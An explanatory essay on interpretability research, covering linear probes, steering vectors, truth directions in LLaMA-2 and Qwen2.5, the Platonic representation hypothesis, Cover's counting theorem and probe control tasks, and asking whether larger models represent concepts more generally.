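# Whether larger language models represent concepts more linearly and abstractly

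## Concepts as directions inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and much of the research on these models is about what those numbers represent. One popular answer, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful, corresponds to a direction in the space of possible lists. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

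If a concept corresponds to a direction, a very simple classifier can detect it inside the model, and developers already monitor their models for harmful requests this way. Several studies have found that such classifiers work better on larger models. This could be because larger models form more general concepts, but there are other possible explanations.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Meta's Llama 3 models a token covers about 3.94 characters of English on average, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model looks up a starting list of numbers for each token in a table and then passes the lists through a stack of layers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for one token at layer l as

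h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here a(l) is the output of the attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and f(l) is the output of the feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. Because each layer adds to the list it receives, the list for the full stop in "Paris is in France." can hold information about the whole sentence by the middle layers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's list by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

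The list h for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Its width d is the number of entries, so a hidden state is a point in a space with d dimensions. If d were 2, one could plot hidden states on paper. The smallest Llama 3 model has a width of 4,096 and the largest 16,384.

### What "larger" can mean

A model's size usually means its parameter count, the number of values adjusted in training. Developers can raise the count by widening the hidden states, adding layers (depth), or enlarging the components inside each layer. They tend to do all three at once, though not in equal proportion. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) lists the dimensions of the seven models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and its layer counts match those in Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

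| Model | Parameters (billions) | Width | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.49 | 896 | 24 |
| 1.5B | 1.54 | 1,536 | 28 |
| 3B | 3.09 | 2,048 | 36 |
| 7B | 7.62 | 3,584 | 28 |
| 14B | 14.77 | 5,120 | 48 |
| 32B | 32.76 | 5,120 | 64 |
| 72B | 72.71 | 8,192 | 80 |

Across the family, parameters grow nearly 150-fold and width about ninefold, but in uneven steps. The 14B and 32B models have the same width, so the 32B model's extra parameters come from more and larger layers. The 1.5B and 7B models have the same depth, and the 7B model is shallower than the 3B. These irregularities help separate the effect of width from the effects of whatever else grew with it, which is impossible in a comparison across the whole family.

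Training data can also grow while parameters, width and depth stay fixed. The parameter count itself can be ambiguous, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, for example, has 34.7 billion parameters in total but uses about 3 billion at a time. Wu and Wei found that classifiers on this model did about as well as expected for an ordinary model with somewhat fewer than 34.7 billion parameters.

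### Linear probes and the directions they find

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The vector w holds one weight per entry of h, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of each entry of h times its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns a score z into a probability between 0 and 1. To fit a truth probe, a researcher runs labelled true and false statements through the model, saves the hidden states at one layer and one token, and looks for the w and b that best predict the labels. Fitting the probe does not change the model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method on image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The choice of layer matters a good deal. On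 Qwen2.5, Wu and Wei got the best results for truth between 64% and 80% of the way through the layers, at every model size.

There is a simpler way to get a direction, which needs no fitting. Average the hidden states of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

The difference-in-means direction v and the probe's weight vector w often point in roughly the same direction, but *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a common situation in which they differ. Suppose truth moves the hidden state along (1,0), while an unrelated feature, such as the formality of the wording, moves it along (1,1). If formality varies equally among true and false statements, the difference in means is parallel to (1,0), the truth direction. The best probe has to ignore formality, so the dot product of its weights with (1,1)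 must be zero. This gives w = (1,−1), which is 45 degrees away from the truth direction. The tilt makes the probe classify better, but its weights no longer show the direction in which the model represents truth.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out a second problem with probes. If the French texts in the training data are mostly about men, a probe for French may partly detect whether a text is about men.

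A probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that it scores a randomly drawn positive example higher than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always orders the pair backwards gets 0. Probe error is 1 − AUROC. Wu and Wei fitted truth probes to successive snapshots of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, during its training. With a million labels, the error fell from 0.286 (more than one pair in four misordered) after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 (one in nine) in the released model, while the model's number of parameters, width and depth stayed the same.

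Researchers have to score a probe on examples it wasn't trained on. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many input numbers can simply fit its training labels, making the measurement meaningless. This risk is greater in wider models, which give the probe more input numbers.

### Steering and feature dictionaries

Unlike probing, steering changes the hidden states while the model runs, to test the effect on the output. The usual method replaces a hidden state h with h + cv, where v is a concept direction and c sets the strength. In an example from Park and colleagues, adding an English-to-French vector switches the output from English to French and, ideally, changes nothing else. The opposite method removes the part of h that lies along the direction, so that hidden states no longer differ along it.

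In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that researchers are too quick to treat probe weights and steering vectors as the same kind of object because both are lists of d numbers. Multiplying a coordinate of the hidden state by ten means that a steering vector's entry there must grow tenfold to have the same effect, while a probe's weight must shrink tenfold. In the formality example, adding the probe's w = (1,−1) to a hidden state adds twice the truth direction and subtracts the formality direction, so trying to make the model treat a statement as true would also make the wording less formal. Good probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that steering with the same vector will work.

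Probes and difference-in-means directions both need labels, so they can only find concepts that somebody thought to label. A feature dictionary starts from the other end. It is a large set of directions W₁, W₂, W₃ and so on, learned from the model's activations alone, such that each hidden state is approximately

h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

with almost all the coefficients x equal to zero for any given token. Ideally each direction stands for one concept. Researchers generally suppose that a model has many more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be exactly perpendicular; *How to track your tangent space* (2026) asks only that they be approximately so. That is less of a squeeze than it sounds, since a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. The usual tool for learning a dictionary is a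 sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild hidden states from a few active components. The best-known result, which Lee and colleagues recount, is a component for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers turned it up, the model's answers drifted towards the bridge.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The model represents truth linearly" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for another.

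The weakest claim is linear decodability, which means that a linear probe predicts the concept's label well on new examples of the same kind. Even an untrained network can have this property. Alain and Bengio put probes on a network for recognising handwritten digits while its layers were still random, and the probes' test error fell from 8% at the input to 2% further in. The random layers had made the digits easier to classify, so decodability alone does not show that a network has learned a concept. It also does not show whether the model uses the information, which only an intervention such as steering can settle. Lee and colleagues accordingly distinguish the formation of a representation from its use.

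A stronger claim is that the concept lies along one direction. A probe can succeed even when this is false, by adding up several weak cues that each have their own direction. One check is to remove the probe's direction from all the hidden states and fit a new probe. If the new probe still works, the concept was spread over more than one direction. Some concepts clearly need more than one direction. For example, several models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

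The third claim is that a direction works across many contexts, so that the one separating true from false statements about cities also separates them in arithmetic, in negated sentences or in Spanish. Only this claim concerns abstraction, since the other two can hold fully for one narrow kind of text without settling whether the direction works elsewhere. Lee and colleagues argue that a statement about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, which implies that a perfect truth probe on sentences about cities is evidence only about such sentences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also notes that directions can drift between layers and between languages. The natural test is transfer, which means fitting the probe in one context and measuring its error in another.

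### A worked example in two dimensions

This example uses a model of width 2 and two kinds of sentence. Context A has the form "x is larger than y", and context B has the form "x is smaller than y". For simplicity, all true sentences in a context share one hidden state, and all false ones share its negative. The probe's weights are the difference-in-means direction, and b is zero.

In case 1, true A sentences sit at (1,0) and false ones at (−1,0), while true B sentences sit at (−1,0) and false ones at (1,0). The probe from A has w = (1,0) − (−1,0) = (2,0). On A, it gives true sentences a score of 2 and false ones −2, so it classifies them all correctly. On B, true sentences score −2 and false ones 2, so the probe misclassifies them all.

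The first coordinate records whether the first number is the bigger one, which coincides with truth in A and with falsehood in B. The probe from A looked like a truth probe only because the two properties always matched in its training data.

In case 2, true A sentences are at (1,1) and true B sentences are at (−1,1). The first coordinate still records which number is bigger, but the second now records whether the sentence is true. The direction from A is (2,2) and the one from B is (−2,2). Their dot product is −4 + 4 = 0, so they are orthogonal, and the probe from A scores every B sentence at exactly zero, which is no better than chance. The two contexts still share a truth direction, which can be found by pooling their data. The average true sentence is then at (0,1) and the average false one at (0,−1), so the direction between them is parallel to (0,1), and it separates true from false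 sentences perfectly in both contexts. The data from A alone could not isolate this direction because the two coordinates always have the same sign in A.

In case 3, true A is at (0.2, 1) and true B is at (−0.2, 1), so the truth feature is much larger than the other feature. The probe from A is (0.4, 2). It transfers perfectly to B, scoring true B sentences at 0.4 × (−0.2) + 2 × 1 = 1.92 and false ones at −1.92. True A sentences score only slightly higher than true B sentences, at 2.08.

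| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True A, true B | (1,0), (−1,0) | (1,1), (−1,1) | (0.2,1), (−0.2,1) |
| AUROC, probe from A tested on A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC, probe from B tested on B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC, probe from A tested on B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Angle between the two directions | 180° | 90° | about 23° |
| Direction from joint training | none | (0,1) | (0,1) |

In all three cases, a linear probe can decode the concept perfectly within each context. The cases differ only in how abstractly the concept is represented, so a study that fits and tests its probes on one kind of sentence would report the same score for all three.

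Case 1 has no joint solution because true A sentences and false B sentences share a hidden state. A real model would at least encode which word the sentence contains, but that alone does not help a linear probe. With a third coordinate that is 1 for "larger" and −1 for "smaller", the true sentences are at (1,0,1) and (−1,0,−1), and the false ones are at (−1,0,1) and (1,0,−1). For any weights, the scores of the two true points add up to 2b, and so do the scores of the two false points. No linear probe can therefore put both true points above both false ones, even though the hidden state contains everything needed to work out the truth. A shared truth direction can exist only if the model's own layers combine "which number is bigger" with "which word is it" and write the result into the hidden state.

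A small model trained on records of the board game Othello showed a pattern similar to case 1. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" were 99% accurate. "My piece" means a black piece on black's turn and a white piece on white's turn. The direction for colour therefore flips with every move, just as the direction in case 1 flips between "larger" and "smaller". The model looked non-linear until researchers tried the "my piece" and "your piece" labels.

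Case 2 makes transfer results harder to interpret. A probe trained on a single context may fail on another even if the two share a direction. Success after joint training is also weak evidence of a shared direction when the width is in the thousands, because some direction will often fit both training contexts by chance. A stronger test is to fit a probe on several contexts and evaluate it on one that was left out.

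Marks and Tegmark found similar arrangements for true and false statements in Llama 2 models of different sizes, and inferred that larger models represent more general concepts, each along a direction that serves many contexts. A rival view is that wider models only look more linear, because a probe with more inputs can separate almost any labels more easily, whether or not the concept behind them has become more general. A third view is that directions stay tied to context, so that even in large models a probe picks up something specific to the topic, wording or task used to fit it.

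## The case that larger models form more general concepts

Marks and Tegmark state this view most directly, writing that as language models grow, they "hierarchically develop and linearly represent increasingly general abstractions". On this view, a small model's hidden states mostly record shortcuts, such as the fact that "Beijing" and "China" often appear together. That shortcut helps to predict whether "Beijing is in China" is true but gives the wrong answer for "Beijing is not in China". A larger model can compute whether the statement is true and represent the result along a direction that works with or without the "not". If this is right, probes improve with size because larger models contain more general concepts, and the improvement should be clearest when a probe trained on one topic is tested on another.

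### True and false statements in LLaMA-2

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark studied the 7B, 13B and 70B models of Meta's LLaMA-2 family. Those models are now far behind the best ones, but this line of argument started with their study, and researchers were still re-analysing its scores in late 2026.

Truth probes already existed in 2023, and they had a basic flaw. Levinstein and Herrmann had shown that one set of them failed on statements containing the word "not", which suggested that they were detecting something that merely went along with truth in their training data. Marks and Tegmark therefore asked whether a model has one representation of truth that covers different topics and sentence structures. They built several small datasets, each with one topic and one template:

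- "The city of [city] is in [country]."
- "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'."
- "x is larger than y", with the numbers written out as words.

They kept the statements simple because they wanted to know how models represent the facts they have learned, rather than how many they have learned. They also made versions that reverse which statements are true, by adding "not" to the city and translation statements and using "x is smaller than y" for the numbers. Other datasets join two city statements with "and" or "or". For harder tests, they took three collections of messier claims from earlier work, such as "ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg".

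Such data can easily go wrong. For its false city statements, *The Geometry of Truth* drew each wrong country about as often as it appears as a right answer, since otherwise a probe could learn that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. It used only numbers from 51 to 99, excluding multiples of ten, because LLaMA-13B spaces small numbers much further apart than large ones, and size would have swamped everything else. That leaves 45 numbers and 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs.

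A supposed truth direction might only track how probable a sentence is. Truth and the log probability that the 70B model assigns to a sentence correlate at 0.85 for the plain city statements and 0.95 for the plain translations. For the negated versions, the correlations are negative, at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model rates "France" as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. A probe for probable text would therefore get most negated statements wrong. As a control, Marks and Tegmark also built a dataset called "likely", with 10,000 pieces of non-factual text that end in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable one. A probe fitted on this dataset learns about probability but nothing about truth.

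### From surface features to a shared direction

Marks and Tegmark took the hidden state at the full stop of each statement, a position they had located by swapping hidden states between true and false prompts. Each hidden state in the 13B model has 5,120 numbers, so they plotted the states in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

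PCA doesn't use the true/false labels, so a PCA plot separates true statements from false ones only if truth is among the largest differences between the sentences. The two groups separated clearly at 13B and 70B in the datasets that Marks and Tegmark constructed. Some of that separation is by design, though, since sentences with a fixed template and topic differ in little besides truth.

The number comparisons gave the most striking differences between sizes:

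- At 7B, the statements formed clusters by surface wording, such as whether they contained the token "eighty".
- At 13B, true and false statements separated, but along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than".
- At 70B, both kinds separated along a common direction.

A similar sequence appeared across the layers of the 13B model. The directions separating true from false city statements were opposite for plain and negated statements in early layers, roughly at right angles by layer 12, and shared in later layers. Marks and Tegmark interpreted both sequences as the same progression from surface features to abstract ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also found probes that invert on negated statements in early layers and recover in the middle ones.

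Their explanation needs only two features, as in the two-dimensional worked example. One tracks truth in both datasets, and the other flips sign between them, as the association between a city and its country would for plain and negated statements. The feature along which the hidden states vary more dominates the picture.

Let t be the strength of the truth feature and a the strength of the association feature. With true plain statements at (a, t) and true negated ones at (−a, t), the angle θ between the two difference-in-means directions satisfies

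cos θ = (t² − a²) / (t² + a²)

The angle is about 127 degrees if association is twice as strong as truth, 90 degrees if they are equally strong, and about 53 degrees if truth is twice as strong. So a gradual rise in t relative to a can take a model from opposite directions to a shared one, without a concept of truth suddenly appearing.

Combining statements with their opposites cancels the association feature, so Marks and Tegmark could predict that probes trained on both would transfer better.

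### Transfer between topics

Marks and Tegmark fitted probes on city statements, number comparisons and the "likely" texts, and tested them on every true/false dataset. They used logistic regression (the standard way of fitting a linear probe), difference-in-means directions, and a method that needs pairs of opposite statements but no labels. Probes fitted on city or number statements together with their opposites transferred better, with higher average accuracy, than probes fitted on one kind of statement alone. With the city data, most of the gain came from negated translations, which might be because the probe had already seen the word "not". Shared wording can't explain the gain from adding "smaller than" to "larger than", because neither kind of statement resembles the other datasets.

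Average accuracy on new datasets was also higher for the two larger models than for the 7B model. At 13B and 70B, probes fitted only on the two kinds of number comparison classified over 95% of the Spanish translation statements correctly, whichever method Marks and Tegmark used. Probes that relied on the wording of number comparisons would be unlikely to do this. The probability of the text doesn't explain this accuracy well either. Probes fitted on the "likely" texts did well on plain translations, where true statements are also probable, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements are improbable.

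Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested the wording explanation by fitting classifiers to the words and letter sequences of the statements, without using a language model. Within a single number dataset, these classifiers reached 97% to 99% accuracy, so a high probe score there is almost no evidence about the model. The same is not true of transfer, for which the table compares this wording-only baseline with the published accuracies of the difference-in-means probes. Chance is 0.50.

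| Fitted on | Tested on | Wording alone | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both number comparisons | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Cities only | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The top two rows are strong evidence that both models have a truth direction that spans topics. In the pictures of the 13B model, the two number comparisons separate along opposite directions, yet a probe fitted on both reaches 97% on translations. The 13B model therefore already had a shared direction, but the association-like feature was larger. So the concept seems to have become more prominent between 13B and 70B, not to have first appeared at 70B.

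The evidence that it became more general over that range is thin. The "larger than" probe does go from almost completely inverted to roughly chance, as predicted, but chance accuracy would be expected if the directions were at right angles, and it falls short of the shared direction in the 70B picture. The city probe gets worse, classifying three quarters of the negated statements correctly on the 13B model but barely more than a third on the 70B model. The 70B model may well still have a shared direction that city statements alone don't isolate, but that would mean a larger model doesn't always make the general direction easier to find from narrow data.

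Marks and Tegmark listed several limits. They studied only one model family at three sizes, which is very few for a trend. Because the statements were simple and uncontroversial, the probes could be detecting whether a statement is commonly believed or verifiable rather than whether it is true. Separating these possibilities would require false statements that most people believe. They also couldn't explain why, at 70B, the difference-in-means probe fitted on cities and negated cities did poorly overall while the one fitted on number comparisons did well. However, they found that shifting hidden states along the probe directions changed whether the models labelled a statement true or false.

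Later work extends part of the claim beyond one model family. Wu and Wei found that the error of truth probes falls with model size in all five families they tested. But they trained and tested each probe on the same kind of statement, so this trend is evidence about linear decodability rather than generality. On generality, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that broad and narrow truth directions coexist in the same model.

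### Why scale might have this effect

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) offer a reason why larger models should arrive at more general concepts, which the LLaMA-2 results don't provide. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they hypothesise that networks trained on different data and for different objectives, including both image and language models, are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". On this view, pictures and sentences are like the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, which gives the hypothesis its name. They are cast by the same world, and a network that predicts them well enough ends up modelling that world.

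"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" describes three pressures toward more general representations, one of which is the number of tasks a model has to perform. Every task rules out some ways of representing the data, so fewer representations are good for a hundred tasks than for ten. A network that only completed sentences about capitals could do well with associations between names. Internet text also includes denials, corrections and arguments, and a representation of truth would help a network predict all of them.

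Another pressure is capacity. If an objective has a best representation, a small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks can end up with different approximations. A larger network can express more functions, so it is more likely to be able to express the best representation.

Greater capacity could also work against generality. A very large network has room for a separate truth direction for every topic, and the capacity argument doesn't rule this out. Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, even without an explicit penalty for complexity, and Huh and colleagues propose that this tendency gets stronger with size. Extra capacity would then widen the choice of solutions, while the bias towards simple ones would narrow it again. This simplicity premise matters most for the question of general concepts, because a single direction for all topics is plausibly simpler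 than hundreds of local ones. It also seems the hardest premise to check in a large language model.

They also give a mathematical account of where the convergence might lead. Suppose the world consists of discrete events, and each kind of observation, such as an image or a word, matches the events one to one. A network learns to judge whether two observations a and b occurred close together. For a certain family of learning methods, the best solution gives them vectors f(a) and f(b) whose dot product is

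f(a)·f(b) = log[P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If "orange" makes up 1% of colour words overall but 4% of those near "red", the value is log 4, or about 1.39. Because observations match events one to one, pictures of red and orange things have the same co-occurrence probabilities as the words. An image model and a text model should therefore arrive at the same table of similarities. Huh and colleagues tested this with colours and found that co-occurrence in images and in text gave roughly the same arrangement, and that both resembled how people perceive colours.

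"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measures convergence in real models by giving two models matched data, such as Wikipedia images to one and their captions to the other. For each item, it finds the k nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear in both lists. The alignment score is the average fraction of neighbours shared, from 0 to 1. Among 78 image models, those that did better on a range of tasks aligned more closely with one another. Language models that predicted text better also aligned more closely with image models, although in most cases neither kind had been trained on the other's data.

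The highest alignment Huh and colleagues report in that comparison is only 0.16, and they say they don't know whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that convergence weakens under stricter agreement between metrics. Huh and colleagues also concede that some information exists in only one medium; for example, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". This limit matters here because truth and harm are abstract concepts, closer to that sentence than to the colour red.

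Huh and colleagues argue that different models become alike. If two models had exactly the same dot products between hidden states, one set of hidden states would be a rotation of the other, and a linear probe could do equally well on both. So convergence would make probe results more uniform across large models. But it wouldn't by itself give each concept a single direction, because models could also converge on a representation in which truth takes a different direction for each topic. The argument that each concept has a single direction therefore also depends on the appeal to simplicity or something like it.

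Brain scans provide an outside test of the same pressures. If brains also model the world, then larger models, and models trained on more tasks, should match brain activity better. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and concluded that they support this hypothesis. In one study, researchers predicted brain activity from models' hidden states, and their accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size. The results for tasks are more mixed. Across 25 models, training on many kinds of instruction improved the match by 6% on average, but another study found no significant benefit after controlling for size. One of the reviewed studies challenges the hypothesis, because the benefit of larger models shrank or even reversed once the researchers controlled for the width of the hidden states.

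### What the view predicts

If larger models form more general concepts, the gap between a probe's error on its own kind of data and its error on a new kind should shrink as models grow. If both errors fell but the gap stayed the same, that would be much weaker support. The gap should also shrink when a model gets better without getting wider, as between the 14B and 32B models of Qwen2.5. Narrow training data should also matter less as models grow, so the fall from 0.75 to 0.37 on negated cities counts against the view.

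The hypothesis predicts that a truth probe fitted on English sentences should also work on Spanish ones, and work better in larger models, because an English and a Spanish sentence about the same fact are two observations of one event, like the word and the picture in the colour example. The translation statements in LLaMA-2 don't test this, since they are English sentences about Spanish words. But Huh and colleagues cite an earlier result in which researchers connected the input half of a model trained on one language to the output half of a model trained on another, and the combination worked without a trained connecting layer.

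If this view is right, the implications for stronger models are mostly encouraging. A monitor fitted to known kinds of harmful request should catch unfamiliar kinds more reliably as models improve. Huh and colleagues also expect larger models to make fewer false statements and amplify bias in their training data less, provided that data is rich and varied enough.

An older version of this view is less optimistic about the most capable models. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger reports that Olah, an interpretability researcher, had noticed that better image models tend to have clearer concepts. Olah suggested that weaker models rely on confused concepts because they lack the capacity to express the right ones. He expected concepts to keep getting clearer up to about human-level performance, then to stay crisp but become alien to people. Linear structure could then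 persist while probes for human concepts got worse, because the strongest models would use concepts that nobody has labels for.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that this curve holds for language. In an exchange quoted in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he points out that single-layer language models are easier to understand than large ones, and says this is completely unlike images. The reply was that Olah's curve starts high for very simple models and then dips, so large language models might still be in the dip. This is possible, but it makes the curve hard to test. If probes for human concepts worked worse on a stronger model, one could say either that its concepts were still confused or that they had already become alien.

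## The case that wider models only look more linear

A linear probe has 896 weights on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 8,192 on the 72B model, and with enough weights it can separate almost any two groups of points, including random ones. Probes' better results on larger models may therefore come from the extra weights rather than from a change in the models' concepts.

### Cover's counting theorem

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how often a random labelling can be separated. Take N points in d dimensions and label each one positive or negative, which can be done in 2^N ways. A labelling is separable if some hyperplane through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) has all the positive points on one side and all the negative ones on the other. If the points are in general position, meaning that no d of them lie in one such hyperplane, the separable share is

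P(N, d) = 2^(1−N) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

For four points in a plane, this gives (1 + 3)/8, or one half. We can check the result by rotating a line through the origin. In a full turn, the line crosses each point twice, and each crossing produces a new labelling, so the line produces 8 of the 16 possible labellings.

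The general formula comes from adding points one at a time. Let S(N, d) be the number of separable labellings of N points in d dimensions. Each labelling allows at least one label for a new point, and it allows both if a separating hyperplane can pass through that point. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through the new point removes one dimension, so S(N, d−1) of the labellings allow both, and S(N+1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d−1).

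The share is 1 when N is no larger than d, one half when N = 2d, and close to zero when N is much larger than 2d. The change is abrupt in high dimensions. With 2,000 points, the share rises from about 1% at width 950 to about 99% at width 1,050.

| Qwen2.5 model | Width | Chance that a random labelling of 2,000 points is separable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | about two in a million |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | almost exactly 1 |
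| 72B | 8,192 | 1 |

The approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* makes these numbers easy to check. For large N, the share is about the probability that a standard normal variable falls below (2d − N)/√N. For the 0.5B model, this threshold is −4.65. The probe's constant b acts as one extra dimension, which barely changes the result.

With meaningless labels, a researcher who looked only at training accuracy could see probes fail on the 0.5B model and succeed perfectly on the 1.5B model.

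Real data can break both of the theorem's assumptions. Suppose the hidden state for "x is larger than y" were a vector for x plus a vector for y. Marks and Tegmark's 1,980 number comparisons would then fit in 89 dimensions however wide the model is, far too few to separate random labels. Width is therefore only an upper limit on the number of dimensions a probe can use. According to 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, Cover's reasoning also treats all labellings as equally probable, which real ones are not. Labels that follow a pattern in the hidden states can be separable even when almost no random labelling is.

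### Why held-out accuracy is different

If a new example's label comes from a coin flip, no probe can predict it. The expected accuracy is 50% and the expected AUROC is 0.5, whether the width is 896 or 8,192, even if the probe separates the training examples perfectly.

If anything, extra width makes prediction harder. The share of separable labellings of N points that allow either label for a new point is S(N, d−1)/S(N, d). With 2,000 points, this share is about four fifths at width 896 and almost 1 at width 1,536. A probe that predicts new labels well at width 8,192 must be using some regularity in the hidden states.

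Simple overfitting does not explain the trend that Wu and Wei found. They scored their probes on 36,000 separate examples. Their single-layer probe also had a million training labels, far past the tipping point of 2d, which is 16,384 for the 72B model. Giving the probe more freedom on the same hidden states, by adding a hidden layer of 256 units, changed AUROC by an average of −0.001 across 13 models.

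### Retained information

A better version of the objection concerns what a wider hidden state contains. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation keeps all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A linear probe is much less flexible, but it can still learn a good deal by adding and subtracting the values in the hidden state.

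Suppose one coordinate of a model's hidden state holds the size of x and another holds the size of y. A probe with weights (1, −1) computes x − y, which is positive exactly when "x is larger than y" is true. The probe would also be right about pairs it wasn't trained on, although the model never compared the numbers. Now suppose a narrower model has room only for x. A probe can still use the fact that larger values of x make the statement more likely to be true, but its held-out error is about 0.17. The error falls to zero in the wider model, even though neither model has a concept of truth.

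Transfer tests reveal this kind of probe because it ranks "x is smaller than y" statements exactly backwards and has no basis for ranking Spanish translations.

### Greater knowledge

Larger models also store more facts. A model that has never encountered the television personality Bruce Darnell can't represent whether "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, no matter how general its concept of truth is.

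A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose models of every size have the same perfect truth direction, and a model knows a share q of the statements. Known true statements score 1, known false ones −1 and unknown ones 0. The probe then fails to rank a true statement above a false one only if the model knows neither, and such ties count half, so

probe error = (1 − q)²/2

On Wu and Wei's truth data, the error of a probe that reads every layer falls from 0.18 on Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.056 on the 72B model. In this calculation, q would have to rise from 40% to about 67% to produce that drop. This is only an illustration, since real knowledge isn't all or nothing, but a difference like that between the two models doesn't seem far-fetched. Knowledge could then explain the whole trend, with no change in how general the concept is.

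The objection also applies to transfer. A probe fitted on cities can have the right direction and still fail on companies because the model lacks information about them.

### Probe settings, layers and datasets

Researchers' choices can also favour large models. Most linear probes include a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from fitting noise. A penalty that suits a width of 8,192 may be too strong or too weak at 896. Wu and Wei rescaled the hidden states and chose among eight penalties for each run instead of using one fixed value.

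Choosing the best layer gives a deeper model more chances to score well by luck, but this effect is probably small. If each layer's score had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 80 layers would beat the best of 24 by only about 0.005 on average. Wu and Wei also tried the same number of depths at every size within each model family, so their larger models had no extra chances.

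Easy datasets are a bigger worry. If the words alone reveal the label, as they do in many public safety datasets, a model can get a better probe score just by encoding the words more completely.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed a test for probes that succeed by memorising. Their example is part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe that memorises a word's tag can still predict it when the word appears in a new sentence. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

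They fitted their probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform alike on the real task but differ greatly in their ability to memorise, and even the linear probe gets 71% of the meaningless tags right. Testing on held-out sentences therefore doesn't rule out memorisation when the training and test data share words. Memorisation could also affect the number comparisons, where the same 45 numbers appear in both sets.

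Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the order. Linear probes were 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because it gives them easier access to each word's identity. A larger model's lead over a smaller one could have the same cause, so a study of model size needs control scores for every model.

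*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes, and researchers now adapt them to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the controls' by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

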